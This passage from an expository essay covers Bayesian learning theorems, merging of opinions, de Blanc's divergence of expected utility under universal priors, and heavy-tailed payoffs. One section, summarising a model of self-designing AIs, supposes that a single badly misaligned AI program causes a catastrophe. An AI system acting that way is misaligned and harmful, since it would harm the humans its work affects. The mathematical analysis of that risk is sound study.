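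Schwartz's theorem covers every truth that meets the conditions, while Doob's covers almost all truths but doesn't identify which ones. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) treats this as the main advantage of Schwartz's theorem. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of data that fall in an interval of known width but unknown location. Any error about the location makes D infinite, so no prior can meet the first condition, but the agent still learns the location. Choi and Ramamoorthi also found a case in which the agent learns the truth at a slower than exponential rate, which surprised them because they had believed that consistency with independent observations always came at an exponential rate.

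In the signal example, relatively few extra observations could offset a large payoff because learning was exponential. Progress against rare catastrophes is slower because β depends on the neighbourhood. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that a catastrophe has a frequency above f is (1 − f)ⁿ⁺¹ after n clean trials. This falls below 10⁻¹⁵ after about 35,000 trials if f is one in a thousand, but only after about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ trials if f is 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that the frequency exceeds any fixed value falls exponentially, while the average frequency under the posterior falls more slowly.

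All these results assume that the agent's hypothesis space contains the truth, or at least hypotheses arbitrarily close to it. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that otherwise, under some regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest D from the truth, however wrong they are. Evidence can then strengthen a false extreme-stakes hypothesis. Suppose that the hypothesis in the running example implies that a certain coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that the agent's only alternative is 30%. If the coin is really fair, 60% fits better (its D is 0.02, compared with 0.09). After about 200 tosses, the agent will typically think the hypothesis as likely as not. Its influence will have risen from 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁴ units, and further tosses will tend to increase it.

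### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the central theorem about merging in 1962. It measures disagreement by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two agents give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

Suppose one agent is sure that a coin is fair and another is sure that it lands heads 60% of the time. Their probabilities differ by only 0.1 for a single toss, but over an infinite series of tosses they can differ by 1, the maximum, because the first agent is certain that half the tosses will be heads in the long run and the second is certain that they won't.

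*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) states the theorem precisely. Suppose P and Q are countably additive probability functions over infinite series of observations, which means that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose also that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability 1, the total variation distance between P's and Q's forecasts for the entire remaining future goes to zero.

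Q can be a second agent's opinion or the process that generates the data. In the second case, P's forecasts become accurate. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that if absolute continuity holds in both directions, the forecasts merge with probability 1 according to both agents. Unlike Doob's theorem, the merging theorem doesn't require independent observations. Absolute continuity holds if P gives the true process any positive probability, even one in a million, because anything P rules out must then be impossible under the true process too.

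The proof follows the Bayes factor between the two opinions,

Lₙ = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations).

By P's lights, Lₙ is a martingale that never goes below zero, so it converges to some limit L. Absolute continuity ensures that L records every difference between the two opinions, in the sense that Q(A) is the average of L under P over the event A. It follows that L is positive with Q-probability 1. After n observations, the distance between the two forecasts is

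½ E[ |L/Lₙ − 1| ],

where the average uses P's probabilities given the data so far. As Lₙ approaches L, the ratio approaches 1, and a further technical step shows that the average goes to zero. Intuitively, once the Bayes factor has settled, no future event can be much more probable for one agent than for the other, because seeing that event would move the Bayes factor again.

Pomatto and colleagues prove that absolute continuity is close to necessary for merging. If P gives every finite series of observations a positive probability and merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. The reason is simplest when both are countably additive. Suppose P gives an event probability 0 and Q gives it a positive probability. No finite amount of data can raise P's probability for the event above 0. But on the series where the event occurs, Q's probability for it approaches 1,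 so the gap between the two probabilities approaches its maximum.

Convergence can also fail without countable additivity. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference do not require it, and Pomatto and colleagues describe an agent that satisfies them but never merges with an opinion compatible with its own. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a process will at some point start producing only 0s. It gives each possible starting date a probability of zero, so for any given date, it is certain that the change, if it happens, will come later. No finite record can then count as evidence for or against the change, so the agent stays at 50% forever, even if the process never changes.

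### Agreement about the near future

In 1994, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a less demanding standard, *weak merging*, which requires only that the two agents' forecasts for the next observation converge. They and others have used merging to study repeated games, where it can lead rational players towards a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

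The difference between full and weak merging can be large. Take the agent with a uniform prior over the frequency of a catastrophe, and suppose the true frequency is zero. Its probability of a catastrophe on the next trial is 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, which approaches the truth. But its probability that the next m trials will all be clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean trials, an agent with a uniform prior over the chance of catastrophe thinks the next million have only about a 50% chance of being clean. However many clean trials it has seen, it remains certain that a catastrophe will happen eventually. Its forecasts merge weakly with the truth, but the total variation distance over the whole future stays at 1, the maximum. Haldane's prior avoids this problem by giving probability ½ to the catastrophe being impossible. After n clean trials, the probability that no catastrophe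 will ever happen is at least (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the forecasts merge fully. Weak merging may be enough for an agent that cares about the next trial, but not for one that cares about long-run survival.

Blackwell and Dubins' theorem doesn't identify the series of observations on which two opinions fail to merge. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, do this for a form of weak merging between agents whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They use Martin-Löf random series, which pass every statistical test a computer program could specify. For an agent who thinks a coin is fair, a series with two-thirds heads in the long run would fail such a test.

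Huttegger and colleagues' main theorem compares an agent with probabilities ν to rivals with probabilities μ. A rival counts as close enough at the start if the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of ν over μ, calculated under ν, stays below some finite bound however much data arrive. They prove that a series is Martin-Löf random for ν exactly when, for every such rival, the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the one-step forecasts of ν and μ have a finite sum. Also requiring the smallest bound on the expected logarithm to be computable gives a weaker notion called Schnorr randomness. The key to the proof is that the divergence at each step equals the expected increase in the logarithm of the Bayes factor at that step.

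### Do the theorems justify a prior?

Bayesian theory describes how to revise a prior but leaves the choice of prior largely open, and critics have long objected that this makes its conclusions arbitrary. Huttegger and colleagues see merging as an answer, because people whose priors are sufficiently close will end up agreeing, and agreement is "arguably, our best available proxy for objectivity". They stress that this closeness is a substantive condition, since it requires people to share some basic assumptions about the process they are observing.

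In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman criticized the convergence theorems as narcissistic, because "almost surely" in them means with probability 1 according to the agent's own prior. Even an agent that is certain of a falsehood is therefore certain that it will converge to the truth.

Gordon Belot took this further in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). He considers questions about an infinite series of 0s and 1s, such as whether it eventually repeats the same pattern forever. Suppose an agent is open-minded, in that after any finite amount of data, some further data would raise its probability for "yes" above one half and other data would lower it below one half. An adversary could then feed it data that move its probability back and forth across one half forever. The series on which the agent reaches the right answer form a meagre (topologically small) set. The agent nonetheless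 assigns probability zero to its own failure, and Belot objects that Bayesianism requires this kind of arrogance.

But meagre sets needn't be improbable. The series in which the proportion of 1s converges to a limit also form a meagre set, so anyone who took meagreness as a sign of improbability would have to expect a fair coin to have no long-run frequency of heads. Adam Elga replied differently in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), pointing out that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity. Bayesians who reject that requirement can doubt that they will converge, but rejecting it can also lead to problems like that of the agent that stays at 50% forever.

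Diaconis and Freedman suggest why even someone who thinks of probabilities as purely personal should care about consistency. They prove that, under some continuity conditions, a prior is consistent if and only if every other Bayesian is sure that their own forecasts will merge with forecasts based on that prior. This kind of merging is somewhat weaker than Blackwell and Dubins'. Diaconis and Freedman also recommend testing a prior on imaginary data. If the resulting posterior looks absurd, as it would in their measurement example, the agent has reason to change its prior before any real data arrive.

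Earman seems right that the theorems can't justify a prior to someone who rejects its assumptions, but they do show that many differences between priors stop mattering for predictions. How much this limitation matters depends on who is using the theorems. An agent deciding whether to keep investigating has to use its own probabilities anyway, so its confidence that it will learn the truth is relevant to that decision. Someone else who has to rely on the agent needs a guarantee that holds at particular truths, such as Schwartz's.

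### No common deadline

Even where the theorems apply, they cover only what observations can reveal. Merging concerns the probabilities of observable events, and Doob's theorem applies to the hypotheses themselves only by assuming that each one makes different predictions about what will be observed. Two agents can therefore come to agree about everything they will ever see and still disagree about whether a mugger has hidden powers.

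The theorems also describe what happens in the limit, not how soon it happens. If an agent gives the true process a prior probability of at least one in a million, the Bayes factor in favour of the truth over the agent's overall forecasts can never exceed a million. The expected divergences between the agent's one-step forecasts and the true probabilities therefore add up to at most ln(10⁶), or about 13.8, over all time. But these errors can come at any point, including after a very long run of accurate forecasts.

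*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) proves a similar result without assuming true probabilities exist. Two forecasters announce probabilities for each observation, and two sceptics, each starting with one unit of money, bet against one forecaster each. The sceptics can choose their bets so that their combined winnings, on a logarithmic scale, grow as fast as the forecasters' total disagreement. For example, if one forecaster says 50% and the other 60% in about 1,360 rounds, at least one sceptic will have multiplied their money a thousandfold by the end of those rounds. The forecasters therefore can't disagree often if neither sceptic wins much, but the result doesn't set a date after which they must agree.

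The agent may be able to work out how long taming will take for any particular hypothesis, but no single number of observations is enough for all of them. In the running example, if the coin is fair, offsetting the payoff takes about 1,000 tosses for a hypothesis that predicts 60% heads, about 10 million for one that predicts 50.1%, and about 10 trillion for one that predicts 50.0001%.

Other hypotheses agree exactly with the truth until some future date. If a hypothesis implies that the laws of physics will change in a thousand years, and otherwise makes the same predictions as its rivals, a thousand years of observation will barely change its influence. There is a hypothesis like this for every date, so some will always remain untested. A countably additive agent's beliefs can still converge, because the combined probability of the hypotheses with dates still to come must shrink towards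 zero as time passes, though the payoffs attached to them need not shrink.

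## Why expected payoffs can fail to converge when beliefs do

A decision depends on probabilities multiplied by payoffs. If the payoffs of the untested hypotheses grow as fast as their combined probability shrinks, an agent's expected utilities may stay just as large, or have no definite value, even after its forecasts become nearly perfect.

### Bounded payoffs

If payoffs have a finite range, expected utilities do follow beliefs. Suppose every payoff u lies between a and b, and two agents have probability functions P and Q. Their expected utilities satisfy

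|E_P(u) − E_Q(u)| ≤ (b − a) × d(P, Q),

where d is the total variation distance. To see why, note that the first agent's expected utility equals a plus the area under the curve P(u > t) between t = a and t = b. The two agents' curves are never more than d apart, and the interval is b − a wide, so the areas differ by at most the product.

With a range of 10¹⁵ units, the bound guarantees that two agents' expected utilities are within 1 unit only if they agree about every event to within 10⁻¹⁵. Suppose one agent gives the hypothesis in the running example a probability of 10⁻⁶, another gives it 10⁻⁹, and they agree about everything else. The distance between their beliefs is just under 10⁻⁶, which would be close agreement for almost any scientific purpose, but their expected utilities for acting differ by 999 million units.

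If the range of payoffs is infinite, agents with nearly the same beliefs can still have very different expected utilities. One agent might give a probability of 1/n to a payoff of n² that the other agent rules out. As n grows, the distance between their beliefs goes to zero, but the gap between their expected utilities is n, which grows without limit.

When payoffs are bounded, the merging theorem extends from beliefs to expected payoffs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves, for payoffs between 0 and 1, that if an agent's forecasts merge with the true process, the expected utility it calculates for its own policy converges to the policy's true expected utility. Weak merging is enough if the agent discounts later payoffs so that only a bounded number of future rounds matters. For example, an agent that discounts by 1% a round can ignore payoffs more than about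 3,400 rounds ahead, to an accuracy of one part in 10¹⁵.

This convergence covers only the policy the agent follows. As Leike points out, an agent that wrongly believes another policy is worse may never try it, and so never discover its mistake. For example, an agent that always refuses the mugger observes only the results of refusing.

### Lévy's upward theorem

Unbounded payoffs need not cause trouble either, provided that the very large ones are improbable enough. The condition is that the payoff is *integrable*, meaning that its expected size under the agent's prior is finite. Lévy's upward theorem then gives

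E(f | first n observations) → f, with probability 1,

for any integrable payoff f that the complete series of observations would determine. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, call this "one of the cornerstones of Bayesian epistemology". If f is the difference in payoff between acting and refraining, and every extreme-stakes hypothesis is false, then f is just the ordinary cost or benefit of acting. The agent's estimate approaches that figure, so the combined influence of all the extreme-stakes hypotheses goes to zero.

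The proof splits the payoff f into a bounded part g, which depends only on the first m observations, and a remainder r. If the expected size of f is finite, we can choose m and g to make the expected size of r as small as we like, say ε. After m observations the agent knows g exactly, so any error in its estimate of f comes from r. The agent's estimate of the size of r is a martingale that starts at ε, so by Ville's bound the chance that it ever exceeds a level c is at most ε/c. Since we can make ε arbitrarily small for any fixed c, a lasting error of any given size has probability zero. If the expected size of f is infinite, the argument fails because subtracting a bounded g leaves a remainder whose expected size is also infinite.

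If the observations never determine f, the estimate still converges, but only to the expected payoff given everything the agent will ever see. A mugger with hidden powers therefore keeps some influence under this theorem too.

Like the theorems about beliefs, Lévy's theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed to get close to the limit. Huttegger and colleagues identify when a computable rate of convergence exists, meaning an algorithm that calculates how many observations are enough for any desired accuracy. They also use algorithmic randomness to characterize the series of observations along which the estimates converge.

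### A ticket that might pay

A simple example shows how much depends on the payoffs. An agent can buy a ticket for 1 unit at any time. The agent assigns probability ½ to the null hypothesis that the ticket will never pay and divides the other ½ among infinitely many hypotheses. Hypothesis k has prior probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and predicts k − 1 uneventful rounds, then a payoff of Vₖ in round k.

After n uneventful rounds, the agent has ruled out the first n hypotheses on the list. Bayes' rule gives each remaining one a probability of 2⁻ᵏ/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ). The probability that the ticket will ever pay is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which roughly halves with every round. The combined influence of the remaining hypotheses is

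Σ 2⁻ᵏ Vₖ / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ), over all k > n.

The table gives this influence for three sets of payoffs. In the last column, hypotheses after the hundredth pay nothing.

| Uneventful rounds | Probability that the ticket ever pays | Influence if Vₖ = 1.5ᵏ | Influence if Vₖ = 2ᵏ | Influence if Vₖ = 2ᵏ up to k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | infinite | 50 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.53 | infinite | 92.6 |
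| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.17 | infinite | 89.9 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000002 | infinite | 50 |
| 99 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹² | infinite | 1 |

When Vₖ is 1.5ᵏ, the sum is 3 × 0.75ⁿ/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ). It drops below the price of the ticket after four rounds and keeps falling by about a quarter per round. The payoff is integrable because the prior shrinks faster than the payoffs grow, so enough observation stops the full list of hypotheses from driving the agent's decision.

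When Vₖ is 2ᵏ, each remaining hypothesis adds slightly less than 1 unit to the expected payoff. No single hypothesis ever adds as much as the ticket costs, but infinitely many remain, so the expected payoff is infinite. After 100 uneventful rounds, the agent thinks the chance of any payoff is below 10⁻³⁰ but would still pay any finite price for a ticket.

If the list stops at k = 100, the influence after n rounds is finite and equals (100 − n)/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ). It rises for the first six rounds, because these eliminate hypotheses that had nearly half of the probability but little of the expected payoff, and then falls by about 1 per round. After 50 rounds, the influence is 50, as it was at the start, although the probability of a payoff has fallen from one half to less than 10⁻¹⁵.

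The ticket's largest possible payoff in this case is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The number of rounds needed still grows only logarithmically with the stakes, since each doubling of the largest payoff adds one round. If the payoffs have no upper limit, no finite number of rounds is enough.

A second agent that is certain the ticket will never pay would value it at zero. After n uneventful rounds, the total variation distance between the two agents' forecasts for the whole future is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so the forecasts merge very quickly. But with Vₖ = 2ᵏ, the agents' values for the ticket still differ by an infinite amount at every stage.

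This persistence is hard to avoid because today's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs after each possible observation. If today's expected payoff is infinite and only finitely many observations are possible, at least one observation must leave it infinite. In the example, that observation is an uneventful round, which the agent will keep seeing if the ticket is worthless.

### De Blanc's theorems

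The main priors that theorists have proposed for an open-minded agent do not fall quickly enough to make expected payoffs converge. A *universal prior* gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis, and more to those with shorter programs. In the example, a payoff in round 10¹⁰⁰ had a probability of about 2 to the power of −10¹⁰⁰. Under a universal prior it is vastly more probable, because a short program can specify the number 10¹⁰⁰.

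The same trick works for payoffs in general. A program that searches for the first outcome worth more than n² units needs a fixed set of instructions plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. Its prior probability is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n, so it contributes about n units to expected utility, and n can be as large as we like.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a rigorous and more general version. It treats the environment as an unknown function on the natural numbers. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output. The agent has already seen the outputs for finitely many inputs and gives positive probability to every computable function that fits them.

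De Blanc also assumes that the prior does not fall too fast. Given any program, a computer must be able to calculate a positive lower bound on the prior probability of the function that the program computes. Finally, the absolute value of the utility must be at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untested input is an infinite sum that does not converge. Bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

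The proof uses a version of the *Busy Beaver* function. For a fixed untested input, let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives, ignoring programs that never halt on that input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

To see why, suppose that some computable function stayed above B from some point on. Adding a constant would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. By the recursion theorem, some program on the list returns F(m), where m is its own number. But then B(m) must be at least F(m), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

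De Blanc next turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis. For inputs the agent has already tested, the hypothesis reproduces the agent's data. For any other input, it runs the record-setting program and returns the first output whose utility is guaranteed to be at least as large as the record. A computer can carry out this conversion, so it can also calculate a number q(x) such that every hypothesis built from a record-setter among the first x programs has a probability of at least 1/q(x).

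Because q is computable, B(x) exceeds q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, some hypothesis has a payoff of absolute value at least B(x) and a probability of at least 1/q(x), so its term in the expected utility has absolute value at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and observes in rounds. The extension assumes that the agent's utility depends on the infinite series of its observations and is *computably unbounded from above*. This means that a program can compute a lower bound on the utility of a series from its beginning, and that these lower bounds can be arbitrarily large. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy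 is undefined.

Expected payoffs can still fail to converge after any finite history, so a finite amount of observation does not solve the problem. De Blanc's environments reproduce with certainty everything the agent has seen so far, so updating on those observations by Bayes' rule does not lower their probability. Evidence eliminates many hypotheses, but infinitely many of these environments remain after any finite set of observations.

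Comparing policies only by their differences in value does not solve the convergence problem. The environments in the proof ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same amounts to the value of every policy and might be set aside in such a comparison. But we can alter each environment to deliver its huge payoff only if the agent's next action is A, and an ordinary payoff otherwise, or to reward action B in the same way. Either change takes only a fixed number of extra instructions, so the proof still works. The influences in favour of A then add up to infinity, and so do those in favour of B, which leaves the difference between them undefined.

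### Good forecasts with undefined expected utilities

Ray Solomonoff developed the universal prior for prediction, where it works extremely well. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, traces its success to a property called *dominance*. If M is the universal prior and μ is any computable process, then for every finite series of observations x,

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ × μ(x),

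where K(μ), written in the exponent as K(u), is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the observations. M then always gives the series so far a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the agent gives the observation that comes next a probability below one half, the probability of the series falls by more than half, so this can happen fewer than 1,000 times, however long the series continues. For a random process with two possible observations, Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors in the agent's forecasts, summed over all time, are at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ), plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit process, that is about 347 plus the constant.

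Dominance also makes expected utilities diverge, and the argument is shorter than de Blanc's. Let m be a universal prior over finite outcomes s. It dominates every probability distribution that a computer can approximate from below, including distributions that add up to less than 1. Suppose that some computable payoff U, which is never negative, had a finite expected value d. Then m(s)U(s)/d would itself be a distribution of this kind, so for some constant c > 0,

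m(s) ≥ c × m(s)U(s)/d.

Dividing by m(s) gives U(s) ≤ d/c, so U is bounded. Every unbounded computable payoff therefore has an infinite expected value, even one that grows as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of some number in the outcome.

*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) uses this style of argument to prove that every universal prior has infinite entropy. The agent learns quickly because it gives every computable process a generous share of probability from the start, but this also lets hypotheses with enormous payoffs outweigh everything else.

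Universal priors depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or more exactly of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a familiar defence, that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. This is reassuring about forecasts, but if two agents have unbounded computable utilities, their expected utilities can't converge to each other in any useful sense, because neither agent's expected utilities are finite.

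### Ways out and what they cost

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid his result. The simplest is to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence but raises other problems. A bound of 10¹⁵ units would also leave the running example unchanged.

Another option is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc describes an agent that values a series of observations by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but he states that its expected value is finite. That holds for his example prior, which gives the i-th program a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, because the complexity of the program's output grows only with the logarithm of i. But the expected value is infinite under the standard universal prior, which gives an outcome of complexity K a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. Tadaki proved that the sum of K × 2⁻ᴷ over all finite strings is infinite.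 So giving up computability doesn't guarantee convergence, and it leaves the agent with goals that it can't reliably evaluate.

De Blanc's 2009 theorem also assumes that utility depends only on the agent's observations. He calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than about their families. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, but such an agent is unlikely to be better off, because a short program can describe a world with 3↑↑↑↑3 hidden victims about as easily as it can describe a series of observations. De Blanc thinks his argument may extend to some utility functions that depend on the world.

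The agent could instead consider fewer hypotheses. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, unintentionally shows how this would work. It lists possible worlds, giving the i-th a probability of 3/4ⁱ and a payoff of at most 2ⁱ, so the expected utility is at most 3. Commenters pointed out that de Blanc doesn't let the agent choose which worlds to consider. For any world on the list, another computable world fits the same data but behaves completely differently elsewhere, and the agent must give that one a positive probability too.

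An agent with the shorter list would have finite expected utilities, but it would have to be certain that every world left off the list is false. The post's example is ruling out that the laws of physics hold at all times except on one particular date. Hutter notes that the larger the class of hypotheses, the weaker the assumption that it contains the truth, so even this seemingly harmless exclusion makes the assumption stronger. An agent whose list omits the truth may end up certain of something false.

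It is also not obvious which hypotheses to drop. Excluding those that take a long time to compute would not be enough if the agent's utility depends on numbers that a hypothesis describes without computing, because writing down "3↑↑↑↑3" takes almost no time.

One commenter on the same post thinks people easily "oversell" de Blanc's result, because it depends on a strange requirement. The prior must have a computable lower bound even for programs that might never halt and so might not describe a hypothesis at all. Without this requirement, the agent could make each hypothesis less probable in proportion to its payoff, and the agent's expected utilities would converge. But a universal prior meets the requirement automatically, because a program's length sets a floor on its probability whether or not it halts. The objection therefore shows only that some priors over all computable hypotheses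 avoid the problem, and the universal priors normally used are not shown to be among them.

One can also accept infinite expected utilities and try to compare them. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns them infinite numbers, built from an infinite quantity ω, by adding up the contribution of each level of utility in order. The St Petersburg gamble, a game with an infinite expected payoff, gets the value log₂(ω), and a probability p of playing it is worth p times as much.

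The method would assign the ticket with Vₖ = 2ᵏ a value of (log₂(ω) − n)/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ) after n uneventful rounds. That is half of log₂(ω) at the start and about two thirds of it after one round. Each uneventful round removes only a finite amount of value, but it makes every remaining hypothesis slightly more probable, which adds an infinite amount. The ticket would therefore become more valuable every time it failed to pay. The method also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which normally prevents one prospect from being infinitely better than another.

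### Bounded utility in models of learning agents

In most models of agents with universal priors, expected payoffs cannot diverge because payoffs are bounded by definition. The best known of these models is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) generalizes such agents but still restricts utility to between 0 and 1.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue any continuous utility function over histories of actions and observations. A utility function is continuous if the gap between the best and worst utility still possible shrinks to zero as a history unfolds. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any such function.

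In this setting, a continuous utility function must be bounded, because there are only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. If utility had no upper limit, it would also have none among the histories that share some particular first step, none among those that also share some particular second step, and so on. Together, these steps form a single infinite history. Utility could not be continuous at that history, because it would have no upper limit among the histories that share its first steps, however many steps they share.

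Bounded utility alone would not guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t. Its utility never exceeds 1, and every policy has a well-defined expected utility, but no policy is best because waiting one more step before pressing always gives a slightly larger reward.

Wyeth and Hutter also examine hypotheses that stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, which leaves some of the agent's probability unassigned. One approach treats this missing probability as a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance and valuing each policy with a *Choquet integral*. For bounded utilities, the integral equals the lowest expected utility across all ways of assigning the missing probability. For unbounded utilities, it can still be infinite. This pessimism would not have helped against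 de Blanc's environments, because they never stop making predictions.

The same condition appears in Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, which models AI systems that design their own successors. Each program produces descendants, and the computing power people give them determines the program's fitness. Suppose that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed positive chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. Harris proves that almost the whole population then eventually has a fitness close to the highest reachable value.

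It doesn't follow that the population's expected utility to humans approaches the utility of programs with that fitness. Harris proves that it does converge this way if the average utility of programs at each level of fitness varies continuously with fitness, and is therefore bounded. In the proof, programs far from the maximum fitness add an error of at most 2M times their share of the population, where M is a bound on the size of the utility. If M is 10¹⁵, their share would have to fall below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for this bound to guarantee an error of less than 1 unit.

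Without such a bound, the conclusion can fail. To represent a single badly misaligned program causing a catastrophe, Harris lets utility be the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. Expected utility can then be minus infinity even as the share of such programs goes to zero. If fitness also has no upper limit, their share need not go to zero. In Harris's example, zero-fitness programs remain nearly a fraction 1 − η of the population while the population's average fitness goes to infinity.

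## Estimating an average when payoffs are heavy-tailed

The agent with the ticket saw only uneventful rounds. An agent that sees many payoffs can estimate their mean by averaging them, but the estimate can take a very long time to become accurate. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent payoffs from one distribution approaches the distribution's mean, if that mean is finite. In a heavy-tailed distribution, though, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as they grow, so a few very rare payoffs can make up most of the mean. The average may be badly wrong until the agent has seen some of them.

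### Averages that never settle

The St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a 1713 letter by Nicolas Bernoulli, has a payoff with an infinite mean. Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul 2ᵏ ducats if this happens on toss k. As with the ticket whose payoffs doubled every round, each k adds the same amount to the expected payoff, here 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 ducat.

Paul's average winnings therefore have no finite value to approach, but they do grow in a fairly regular way. If Sₙ is his total after n games, then

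Sₙ / (n log₂ n) → 1 in probability,

which means that for large n the ratio is very likely to be close to 1. William Feller proved this law, and Gut and Martin-Löf (2015), in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, extend it to biased coins and other payoffs. Very roughly, Paul will average 10 ducats a game over a thousand games, 20 over a million and 30 over a billion. The law also suggests a price of about log₂ n ducats per game if Paul commits to n games in advance.

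To prove the law, we can set aside any win above n log₂ n ducats, because the chance that n games include one is at most 2/log₂ n, which goes to zero as n grows. Below that level there are about log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n possible payoffs. Each adds 1 ducat per game to the expected total, so for large n the expected total is close to n log₂ n. The standard deviation of the total is at most √(2/log₂ n) times n log₂ n, so for large n the total is unlikely to be far from its expected value in proportion to that value.

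Over a single endless series of games, however, the ratio does not converge. Berkes, Györfi and Kevei (2015), in *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit*, note that it keeps returning to about 1 but also exceeds every limit infinitely often. This happens because game n alone pays more than C × n log₂ n ducats with a probability of at least 1/(C × n log₂ n). For any C, these probabilities add up to infinity over all n, and because the games are independent, infinitely many of them will pay that much. Each time, one win is larger than everything Paul has won before combined. If he leaves out his largest win so far, the ratio does converge to 1.

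Averaging can even make large values more likely. In a Pareto distribution with tail parameter α, a loss exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵅ, for any x above 1, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that when the mean is infinite, the average of several independent losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above 1. Researchers have used infinite-mean distributions like this to model nuclear accidents and other catastrophic losses.

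The proof is short for two losses with α = 1. Neither loss can be below 1, so their average is at least x whenever one of them is at least 2x − 1. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))²,

which is greater than 1/x, the probability that a single loss is at least x. For example, a single loss exceeds 10 with a probability of 10%, and the average of two exceeds 10 with a probability of about 11.5%. The average of a million such losses almost certainly exceeds 10. Insurers who share these losses equally are therefore each more likely to exhaust their reserves than if they had kept their own. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* describes extensions to losses that follow different distributions.

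This cannot happen when the mean is finite, because the average of several losses then has the same mean as a single loss and so cannot be more likely to exceed every level. For gains, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that spreading an investment over more such profits improves the investor's chances of exceeding any given return. For losses, expected utility theory gives a risk-averse agent no reason to prefer one loss to the average of several, because both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

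### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

Even when a mean is finite, the agent may be unable to learn it in a reasonable time. Suppose the St. Petersburg game stops after 100 tosses and pays nothing if they are all tails. Its mean is exactly 100 ducats, but the average over a million games will typically be about 20. The chance that any of those games lasts more than 40 tosses is about one in a million, so Paul has almost no chance of telling this game from one that stops after 40 tosses and has a mean of 40.

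Suppose an agent tests the claim that a mean is zero. The test's *size* is the highest probability of rejecting the claim when it is true. Its *power* against an alternative is the probability of rejecting the claim when that alternative is true. A useful test has a small size and a large power. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no test of a mean can have power greater than its size unless the agent can restrict the possible distributions.

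The lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* give a short proof. The theorem concerns any class of distributions with finite means that contains a distribution for every possible mean and also contains every mixture of its members. Take a distribution P with mean m, and choose any other number m′. Mix P with a small chance, 1/j, of drawing from a second distribution H:

G = (1 − 1/j) P + (1/j) H, where H has mean m + j(m′ − m).

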